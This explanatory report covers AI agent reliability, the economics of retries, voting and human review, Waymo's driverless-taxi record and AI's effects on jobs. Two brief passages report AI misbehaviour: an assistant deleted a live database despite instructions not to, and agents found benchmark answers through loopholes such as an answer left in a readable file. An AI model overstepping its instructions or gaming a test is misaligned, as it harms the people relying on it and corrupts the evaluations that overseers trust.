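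The growth trend is more certain than any single estimate of the horizon. In the 2025 study that introduced the measure, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. One contributor to *how to game the metr plot*, a forum discussion critical of the measurements, notes that many curves other than the logistic fit the results reasonably well and still show exponential growth.

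Growth has since sped up. The 80% horizon rose about twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, which METR added to its page 13 months apart. That is one doubling every three to four months. The estimate uses two models, and METR changed its tasks and its fitting method between them.

### The wait for high reliability

How long an employer who needs high reliability has to wait depends on how fast time horizons grow. In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord says that horizons at every success rate can grow by the same factor only if the hazard rate falls by that factor at every stage of a task. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow roughly the same trend as those at 50% and 80%. If they do, the 99% horizon reaches any given length a fixed number of doublings after the 50% horizon does. With a constant hazard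 rate, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, so the lag is about six doublings (2^6 is 64). With k at 0.6, the lag is about ten doublings.

| Success rate needed | k = 1, doubling every 7 months | k = 1, every 4 months | k = 0.6, every 7 months | k = 0.6, every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
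| 99% | 3.6 years | 2.0 years | 5.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 99.9% | 5.5 years | 3.1 years | 9.2 years | 5.2 years |

Suppose agents now succeed at a certain one-hour job half the time. At the faster pace and with k at 0.6, they would succeed 99% of the time in a little over three years and 99.9% of the time in a little over five. The bottom two rows depend on the part of the curve nobody has measured, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. They also cover only single attempts, and retries and checks can make the final result more reliable.

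A high price that falls at a steady rate delays every new ability by about the same amount of time. The need for reliability delays some jobs longer than others, because jobs differ in how much error they can tolerate. Employers could hand over a one-hour job that tolerates frequent failure several years before an equally difficult one-hour job that needs 99.9% reliability. This spreads replacement out over time, so error supports premise 3 better than cost does. But the spread shrinks if horizons double faster. A doubling time of four months instead of seven cuts every delay in the table by more than 40%.

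### What an average success rate leaves out

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how safe they are to use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed four tests of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. By these tests, a reliable system gives the same result on repeated runs, keeps working despite small changes in its conditions, identifies when it is likely to be wrong, and does limited damage when it fails.

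The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, simulated faults in the agents' tools, changed the format of data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

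The consistency score for a task is (2q − 1)², where q is the share of its five runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results for the final version of the paper, in which the average score across tasks ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The preprint had reported lower averages, from 0.30 to 0.75, because a mistake in the formula gave zero to every task whose five runs did not all have the same outcome. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

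*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a separate study, cites an older τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of retail tasks on a single run, but at only 25% on all eight runs. With an independent 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time, so it must have succeeded consistently on some tasks and only sometimes or never on others. The study's own experiments, with 23,392 runs, found that reliability falls more than proportionally as tasks become more complex. Its measure of complexity combines length with the kind of work, so the result can't establish the shape of the hazard curve.

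Most agents recovered well from tool errors and unfamiliar data formats, but some did noticeably worse when Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Rewording had a larger effect on GAIA than on τ-bench. An agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may begin a different search and never return to the right one, while on τ-bench the agent can take only a few kinds of action, which limits the damage from a misreading.

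Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but many still can't tell which of their results are wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help a reviewer find the failures. Rabanser and colleagues also measured how often an agent gave a higher confidence score to a success than to a failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent, which got 80% of tasks right, scored 0.54. An employer who used that agent's confidence to choose which results to check would do little better than one who chose at random.

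The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were not severe. The most common were financial errors, such as charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues used another AI model to judge severity, which adds errors of its own, and 26 tasks are too few to reveal much about rare disasters. The paper also cites failures outside the laboratory. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

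Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. For the final version of their paper, they added models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on the GAIA benchmark. The researchers had also closed several loopholes that let agents find GAIA's answers, including one that left the correct answer in a file agents could open.

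The size of the gap depends partly on how reliability is scored. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the reliability scores are designed to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of results, higher than several agents that completed far more tasks. It also scored 0.92 for robustness, which left later models little room to improve. The conclusion is strongest for consistency, where even the best agent averaged only 0.84 across all the measures, and for recognising failures. It is weaker for calibration, which improved a great deal.

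In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability may still be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Progress could still be steady if those steps are equally hard, because each takes a similar amount of time if the hazard rate keeps halving every few months.

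They also consider the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think unsupervised high-stakes work needs accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. The necessary accuracy is much lower when a person reviews the output before anyone uses it, which is how coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes.

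## Can repeated attempts and checking make an unreliable system dependable?

An employer can make up for an agent's failures by running it again, as long as a person or an automated check catches them. The cost depends on how much work each failure wastes and how expensive the checking is.

### Starting again after every failure

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, worked out what it costs to restart the whole job each time the agent fails. This rough model uses Ord's constant hazard rate. If T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, or half-life, a job of length t takes an average of

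2^(t/T50) attempts

A job five half-lives long therefore needs 32 full runs on average. A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the job, while the agent's rises exponentially, so beyond some length the person is cheaper.

In the base case, the agent has a half-life of five hours and takes 80 steps, at 22 cents each, for every hour of human work. The person costs $150 an hour.

| Length of job | Chance of success | Average attempts | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
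|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 1.1 | $43 | $150 |
| 8 hours | 33% | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 11% | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | 0.002% | 65,536 | $124 million | $12,000 |

Stakenborg argues that cheaper computing can't do much about this, because price only multiplies the cost while the half-life is in the exponent. If r is the person's hourly cost divided by the cost of one attempt at an hour's work, and review is free, the agent and the person cost the same when

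t = T50 × log₂ r

In the base case r is about 8.5, so the break-even length is between 15 and 16 hours. A tenfold fall in price would add about 17 hours, roughly as much as doubling the half-life. Horizons have recently doubled every few months, while a tenfold fall in price takes about a year even on fairly fast estimates, so longer horizons do more than lower prices to extend the jobs an agent can take on.

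Stakenborg concludes that agents will pay for themselves mainly on jobs shorter than a day until their half-lives reach at least 40 hours. But the five-hour figure was soon out of date. At the same price, the 12-hour horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a break-even length of about 37 hours.

The exponential growth also depends on a constant hazard rate. If the hazard rate falls during a task, with k at 0.6, a job five half-lives long takes about six attempts instead of 32. The 40-hour job in the table then takes about 11 attempts and costs around $10,600 instead of $243,000, which is still more than a person costs.

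In another respect, the model underestimates the cost of using agents. It sets the cost of review at 15% of the person's hourly rate for up to four hours, or at most $90 a job. But if only one of 256 attempts is good, someone has to keep checking until they find it.

### Checking piece by piece

Much of the extra work in restarting a job comes from throwing away good work along with bad. Suppose an employer cuts the job of five half-lives into ten equal pieces, checks each one, and repeats only the pieces that fail. Under a constant hazard rate, each piece succeeds 71% of the time and takes an average of 1.4 attempts. The total work is then 1.4 times a single pass through the job, instead of 32 times. The employer makes about 14 checks on average, and about four of them find a failed piece.

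| Number of pieces | Work, in full passes through the job | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 50 | 1.07 | 54 |

Splitting the job into a few pieces reduces both the work and the number of checks. Each further split saves less work and adds more checks, so the best piece size depends on how much a check costs. Splitting is slightly less effective when the hazard rate falls over time, because each new start returns the system to the early period, when failure is most likely. With k at 0.6, a job split into ten pieces takes about as much work as 1.6 passes through the whole job.

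All of this assumes that the job can be divided. Stakenborg accepts that splitting helps but points out that someone has to specify each piece and combine the results, and that an agent working on a later piece may not know what earlier agents learned. Strategic planning, novel research and overall system design often can't be split into independent two-hour units.

Stakenborg estimates that splitting a 24-hour job into four to eight pieces lowers its cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times. The published figures suggest a larger saving. Six four-hour jobs at $195 each cost $1,170, and five handoffs at $15 each bring the total to about $1,245, roughly a third of the $3,600 a person would cost. Lost context may explain the difference, but the post gives no figure for it.

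The calculation also assumes that the check is right. If it misses one failure in ten, about a third of the jobs done in ten pieces will contain an undetected mistake. If the whole job is restarted after each detected failure instead, about three quarters of the jobs that pass will be flawed, because only one run in 32 is good. With a check that catches 99% of failures, those shares fall to 4% and 24%. Repeated attempts can't make an unreliable agent dependable if the check is weak, because each retry gives a bad result another chance to pass.

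### Voting

An employer with no separate way to check an agent's answers can run the agent several times and take the most common answer. If each of five answers has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 94% of the time, but running the agent costs five times as much.

Most of the gain disappears if the errors fall on the same questions. A model that is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest still averages 80%, but a majority vote of five answers is right only 81% of the time. Voting corrects occasional slips on the easy questions but makes a wrong answer more likely on the hard ones.

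*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for this loss. If ρ is the correlation between any two votes, N votes carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five votes are worth about 1.7, and no number of votes is ever worth more than two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same ceiling.

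Taking a majority vote among different models can be less accurate than using the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which model was right. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because weaker models' votes counted as much as stronger models' votes.

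Errors may also become more alike as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture.

Voting helps when the wrong answers differ from one another. A mathematics problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so the right answer can get the most votes even if the model reaches it less than half the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier result in which voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points.

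### A million steps without an error

An experiment that combined splitting with voting produced the longest error-free run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six discs and almost always failed with more.

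Meyerson and colleagues used fresh runs of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for every move. Each run received the strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting positions. The system kept sampling answers for each move until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs of confused reasoning.

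If a single answer is right with probability p, and the only competition is one wrong alternative, the right answer gains a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Without voting, an agent that errs once in 1,000 steps has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring one answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. In the actual run, every move was correct.

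The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Every step was tiny and much like the others, and a short description of the discs contained everything the next run needed. Each step had one correct answer, so a program could count votes by looking for exact matches. The prompt included the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues could also measure the error rate in advance because they already knew the right moves. They acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle.

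Errors were also nearly independent. When the model was run twice on the same 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong in both runs. Even so, one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. A single step on which the model usually gives the wrong answer would have ruined the run, and more voting would have made that failure more likely.

The experiment shows that a small error rate per step need not limit the length of a job, but not that a legal case or a marketing plan can be cut into such steps. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given, and they call it an open question whether some important problems can't be divided this way. In preliminary tests, agents that divided the work themselves got promising results when multiplying large numbers, a task that also has a single exact answer.

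### When people do the checking

In most office work, people do much of the checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how review changed at a software company whose output rose sharply. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before merging it.

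He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, though some of their other methods gave smaller effects.

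The company as a whole produced even more, and it didn't have enough reviewers to keep up.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed more code than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviewers wrote no more comments than before and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

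None of this visibly lowered quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Perhaps human review had been catching few serious defects, in which case the company lost little by cutting it. But a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a lenient reviewer also merges bad code, and unnoticed defects don't lead to reverts. He and colleagues say their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

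This was also a favourable case, because spending on AI tools was unlimited and many of the code repositories were new. AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and that 12% increase could be due to chance.

Review is patchy in open-source software too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

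Earlier arithmetic suggested that employers would run out of human reviewers before they ran out of chips. At He and colleagues' company, the shortage of reviewers limited output only briefly, because the company let AI do more of the checking. This is less safe if the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI author, and the evidence on correlated errors gives some reason to worry that it does.

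### What verification costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of AI's economic effects around this shortage. They expect the cost of automating a task to fall as computing and data accumulate, while the cost of verifying the result remains tied to human time. In their model, verifying a task costs

w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's experience and t is the delay before the outcome shows whether the work was good. The delay is milliseconds for a compiler, the program that rejects badly formed code, and years for an investment in a new company. A reviewer doesn't spend those years reading, but remains responsible for the outcome throughout them.

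More experienced experts judge faster but charge more. If someone with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of experts to shrink, because people learn to judge work by first doing the routine version of it, which employers are handing to AI.

The theory includes no measurements of these costs. Part of its conclusion is also true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution rather than verification once a machine can measure the result, as in a software test, so whatever they still call verification must depend on people.

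Their distinction between easy and slow verification is still useful. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a laboratory can test a predicted protein structure without knowing how the model arrived at it. Tests can check code, and Stakenborg notes that running them during a job also shortens how long an agent can go wrong unnoticed. In such work an employer can let a cheap agent fail many times. At GPT-5's running cost of 76 cents a task on GDPval, an agent that succeeded one time in five would cost under $4 per success if the check were free. If an expert's review of each attempt cost $86, each success would cost about $434, more than the $361 the expert would charge to do the job alone.

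Checks that take little effort to run also have gaps. Software tests cover only the failures their writers thought of. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one.

There may be no quick check for corporate strategy, much of medicine and structural engineering. Catalini and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could establish its long-term harms. An agent can produce a strategy that looks excellent for three quarters and fails in the third year, and by then the company may have used the same agent for a hundred other decisions.

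Where checking is slow and expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use AI without adequate checks rather than keep people in their jobs, because the firm saves the wages while others bear much of the harm. The break-even formula gives the same result. In the earlier example, the firm did better to keep the person when an undetected mistake cost $20,000, but to use AI when it cost $2,000. If customers or the public bear nine-tenths of a $20,000 loss, the firm counts only $2,000 and switches to AI, even though the total cost is higher. For premise 3, this means that frequent errors slow replacement only to the extent that courts, regulators, insurers or departing customers make the employer pay for them.

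## What do driverless cars show about the time from a working system to a replacement for drivers?

Driverless taxis have the longest record of any AI system that had to become both safe enough to work alone and cheap enough to sell. Retries and checks help very little in driving, because nobody can review a left turn before the car makes it.

### From test drives to half a million rides a week

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Between 2010 and 2016, its cars drove about 2.1 million test miles with a person at the wheel who could take over. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* reports 14 crashes over that distance, all of them the other driver's fault. Waymo's simulations predicted seven more crashes, all caused by its own cars, if nobody had been able to take over.

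One self-caused crash every 300,000 miles is good enough for years of demonstration rides in a single car. But in February 2026 Waymo said its fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, and at the old crash rate those cars would cause about two crashes a day.

Waymo removed the safety driver slowly. Its fully driverless cars covered only 65,000 miles between January 2019 and September 2020, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. The company opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. These dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund.

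| Date | Waymo rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

The figures for May 2023 and April 2025 come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and those for May 2024 and March 2026 come from Claire Yubin Oh of Sherwood News. The last figure is from Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances. Rides grew about fivefold a year until spring 2025 and then took 11 months to double. In February 2026, Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* reported that Waymo hoped to reach a million rides a week during the year.

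California's figures show the slowdown more clearly. According to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which used filings to the state regulator, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the April peak. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August.

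Waymo's expansion to new cities has sped up. It operated in four cities at the end of 2024 and in 14 by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) reports a Waymo fleet of more than 4,000 vehicles and lists six cities where Tesla also offers driverless rides.

Six years after Waymo opened to the public, its four thousand cars do at most a few percent of the work of American taxi and ride-hailing drivers. A full-time driver who completes two rides an hour does 80 a week, so Waymo's half a million weekly rides would take about 6,000 drivers. Hundreds of thousands of Americans drive taxis or ride-hailing cars.

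### The safety record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed comparison, and it is Waymo's own research. It takes Waymo's crashes from reports that US regulators require, covering 56.7 million miles without a driver up to January 2025. The human benchmarks use police-reported crashes and total miles driven, matched by place, type of road and type of vehicle.

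Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The 82% figure includes an adjustment for the 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%.

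IIHS reached a similar conclusion by another method. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's cars also ran into the back of other vehicles at a 91% lower rate than human drivers.

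Judging what people would report is subjective. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on very few crashes. The human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city, where the streets may be harder to drive.

Injury statistics also make driverless cars look somewhat safer than they are, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty. Insurance claims partly avoid this problem because they include property damage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles, also published by Waymo, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92%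 fewer injury claims than human drivers.

Waymo's safety record is not evidence that other companies' cars are as safe. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, but most of its competitors publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate those competitors' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but it compares only the mix of crash types, not how often the cars crash.

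Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, is the exception, because earlier mileage reports allowed a comparison with human drivers in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often per mile than human drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often.

Cruise had launched a commercial service there in 2022. In 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged them and probably made their injuries worse. Cruise did not fully report the crash to the federal regulator. It took its whole fleet off the road. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise resumed driving in some cities in May 2024, with safety drivers back in the cars. According to Teoh and colleagues, this crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to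 shut down both companies' programmes.

Cruise lost its entire service to one undetected failure, a loss represented by L in the break-even formula. Part of that loss came from how the company handled the crash, so a more candid operator might have kept its service after the same accident.

### The people who help the cars

A driverless car in a confusing situation can ask a person for advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of them work in the Philippines. The agents advise the cars but don't steer them, and only a US-based response team can move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

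Hubbard counts about 162,000 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, roughly one every 200 miles. The cars are therefore not fully independent, but they need little human time. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes for each of 400,000 rides.

This ratio matters as much as the crash rate. A driver-assistance system that needs an alert person behind the wheel replaces no drivers, however rarely it fails. In GDPval, checking a model's work took more than a quarter as long as doing the job, which is much closer to the human attention a driver-assistance system needs than to what Waymo needs. Remote help works for a taxi because the car can usually detect when it can't handle a situation and stop safely, but the most accurate agent in Rabanser and colleagues' tests could barely distinguish its wrong answers from its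 right ones.

Other companies' practices are harder to judge. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven operators about their remote staff and found that safety practices varied widely and that the industry lacked openness.

### What a ride costs

Waymo doesn't publish what a ride costs to provide, so any cost comparison with human drivers relies on estimates. Sacra estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026. Waymo was then providing more than 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026), so it earned up to $17 a ride. Sacra's figures for December 2025, $284 million a year and 450,000 rides a week, work out to about $12 a ride.

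By a rough calculation, the company could pay $200,000 more for a driverless car than for an ordinary one and still save money by removing the driver, before counting cleaning, charging and repairs. A human driver who clears $20 an hour after expenses and completes two rides an hour costs $10 a ride. Each driverless car does about 125 rides a week, or 6,500 a year, so every $50,000 of its price, including its sensors, adds about $1.50 a ride if the car lasts five years. Two minutes of remote help costs about a dollar at an assumed rate of $30 an hour.

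Driving without passengers offsets some of the saving. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Waymo drove about eight miles for each ride, while the average passenger travelled just over four. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into position for new areas. Human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers, so only the empty miles Waymo drives beyond theirs reduce its saving.

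The largest cost per ride may be development. Sacra lists $11.1 billion of funding for Waymo by 2024, and the company raised another $16 billion in February 2026, reportedly including $13 billion from Alphabet. Recovering the $11.1 billion alone over ten years would take about $43 a ride at half a million rides a week, or about $4 at five million. This development cost per ride is the F/N term that made a bakery's camera unprofitable in Svanberg and colleagues' study. A driverless taxi can be cheaper than a driver on each trip and still lose money for years because it makes too few trips to recover the cost of development.

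### Would AI agents face the same delay?

Waymo's history partly supports the argument from cost and error. By 2016 its cars could drive long distances with few mistakes, but its public service didn't start until 2020, and the company has still replaced few drivers. Rare failures explain much of the first delay, because they take a long time to remove and to measure. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in one fatal crash for every 45 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower rate, a company would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's total mileage didn't pass that distance until 2025.

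An office can often collect its evidence much faster. Showing that an agent gets at least 99.9% of insurance claims right takes about 3,000 claims in a row without a mistake. An office that handles 300 a day could finish in two working weeks, if someone can tell which decisions were right. It could also test the agent safely on old claims or alongside its staff. But where the right answer emerges only after years, the office is worse off than the taxi company, which finds out about most crashes at once.

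Much office work also tolerates errors that no taxi company could accept. A colleague can correct a bad paragraph before the client sees it. An employer can give an agent only the safest tenth of a job and keep people for the rest. Waymo similarly started in a few cities and avoided freeways, but within those limits the car had to handle every situation that arose.

The second delay, from a working service to widespread use, depends mostly on things an office agent doesn't need. Waymo can copy improved software to every car, but it still has to buy the cars and find somewhere to charge and clean them. Waymo's safety data come from roads it had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The company also needs permission to expand. California's regulator approved an expansion to 18 counties in August 2026, and Waymo said it would introduce the service there gradually. By contrast, even on Li and Bye's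 low estimate, the chips shipped through 2027 could run more than 8,000 agents for every Waymo car on the road.

Some agents will also need permission, because medicine, law and aviation have licensing rules. A hospital that let an agent prescribe drugs would face lawsuits over individual mistakes, much as Cruise did. A gap of several years between a convincing demonstration and routine unsupervised use would not be surprising in these fields. The record of driverless cars gives little reason to expect so long a wait for drafting, data entry or most programming.

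## Have AI systems replaced workers in offices and software firms?

By late 2026, AI systems had taken over many tasks in offices and software firms but had replaced few whole jobs. The clearest losses were among freelancers who do small jobs. The evidence of losses among workers in their early twenties was less certain.

### Why doing most of a job may not replace the worker

Suppose an AI system can do nine-tenths of a job instantly and for free, but a person still has to do the rest. Someone who used to need ten days for a project now needs one, so output per worker rises tenfold. Making the system better at its nine-tenths can't raise output further. In general, if AI can't do a share s of the work, output per worker can rise by at most a factor of 1/s.

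If AI lets one worker do the work of ten, the employer may cut jobs. It needs only one of the ten workers if customers want the same number of projects as before, but all ten keep their jobs if a lower price leads customers to order ten times as many.

AI errors leave people with more to do. If an AI system has an independent 95% chance of getting each step of a ten-step job right, it gets the whole job right only about 60% of the time. Someone has to find the other roughly 40% of jobs, which contain a mistake, and may have to check every job to find them.

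In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production in which the value of the output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so one bad task can ruin an otherwise excellent product. He named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, applies the idea to the tasks within a single job. For example, a cook who follows most of a recipe may still produce an inedible dish.

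### Two views of the work that remains

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. He argues that output is limited by "weak links", the steps in a process that AI can't yet do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is not 100 million times more productive.

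The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Let A be the amount of work AI does and H the amount people do, with both set to 1 at the start and given equal weight. A standard formula for output is then

Y = (½A^(−r) + ½H^(−r))^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

An unlimited amount of AI work doubles output if the elasticity σ is 0.5, but raises it by only 26% if σ is 0.25. Inputs with smaller weights raise output less. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the US only about 2% richer.

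Jones concludes that growth will speed up greatly only after AI takes over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that the dangers may arrive sooner than the gains, because damage to one link can do great harm. An AI system that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system before most of the economy has benefited.

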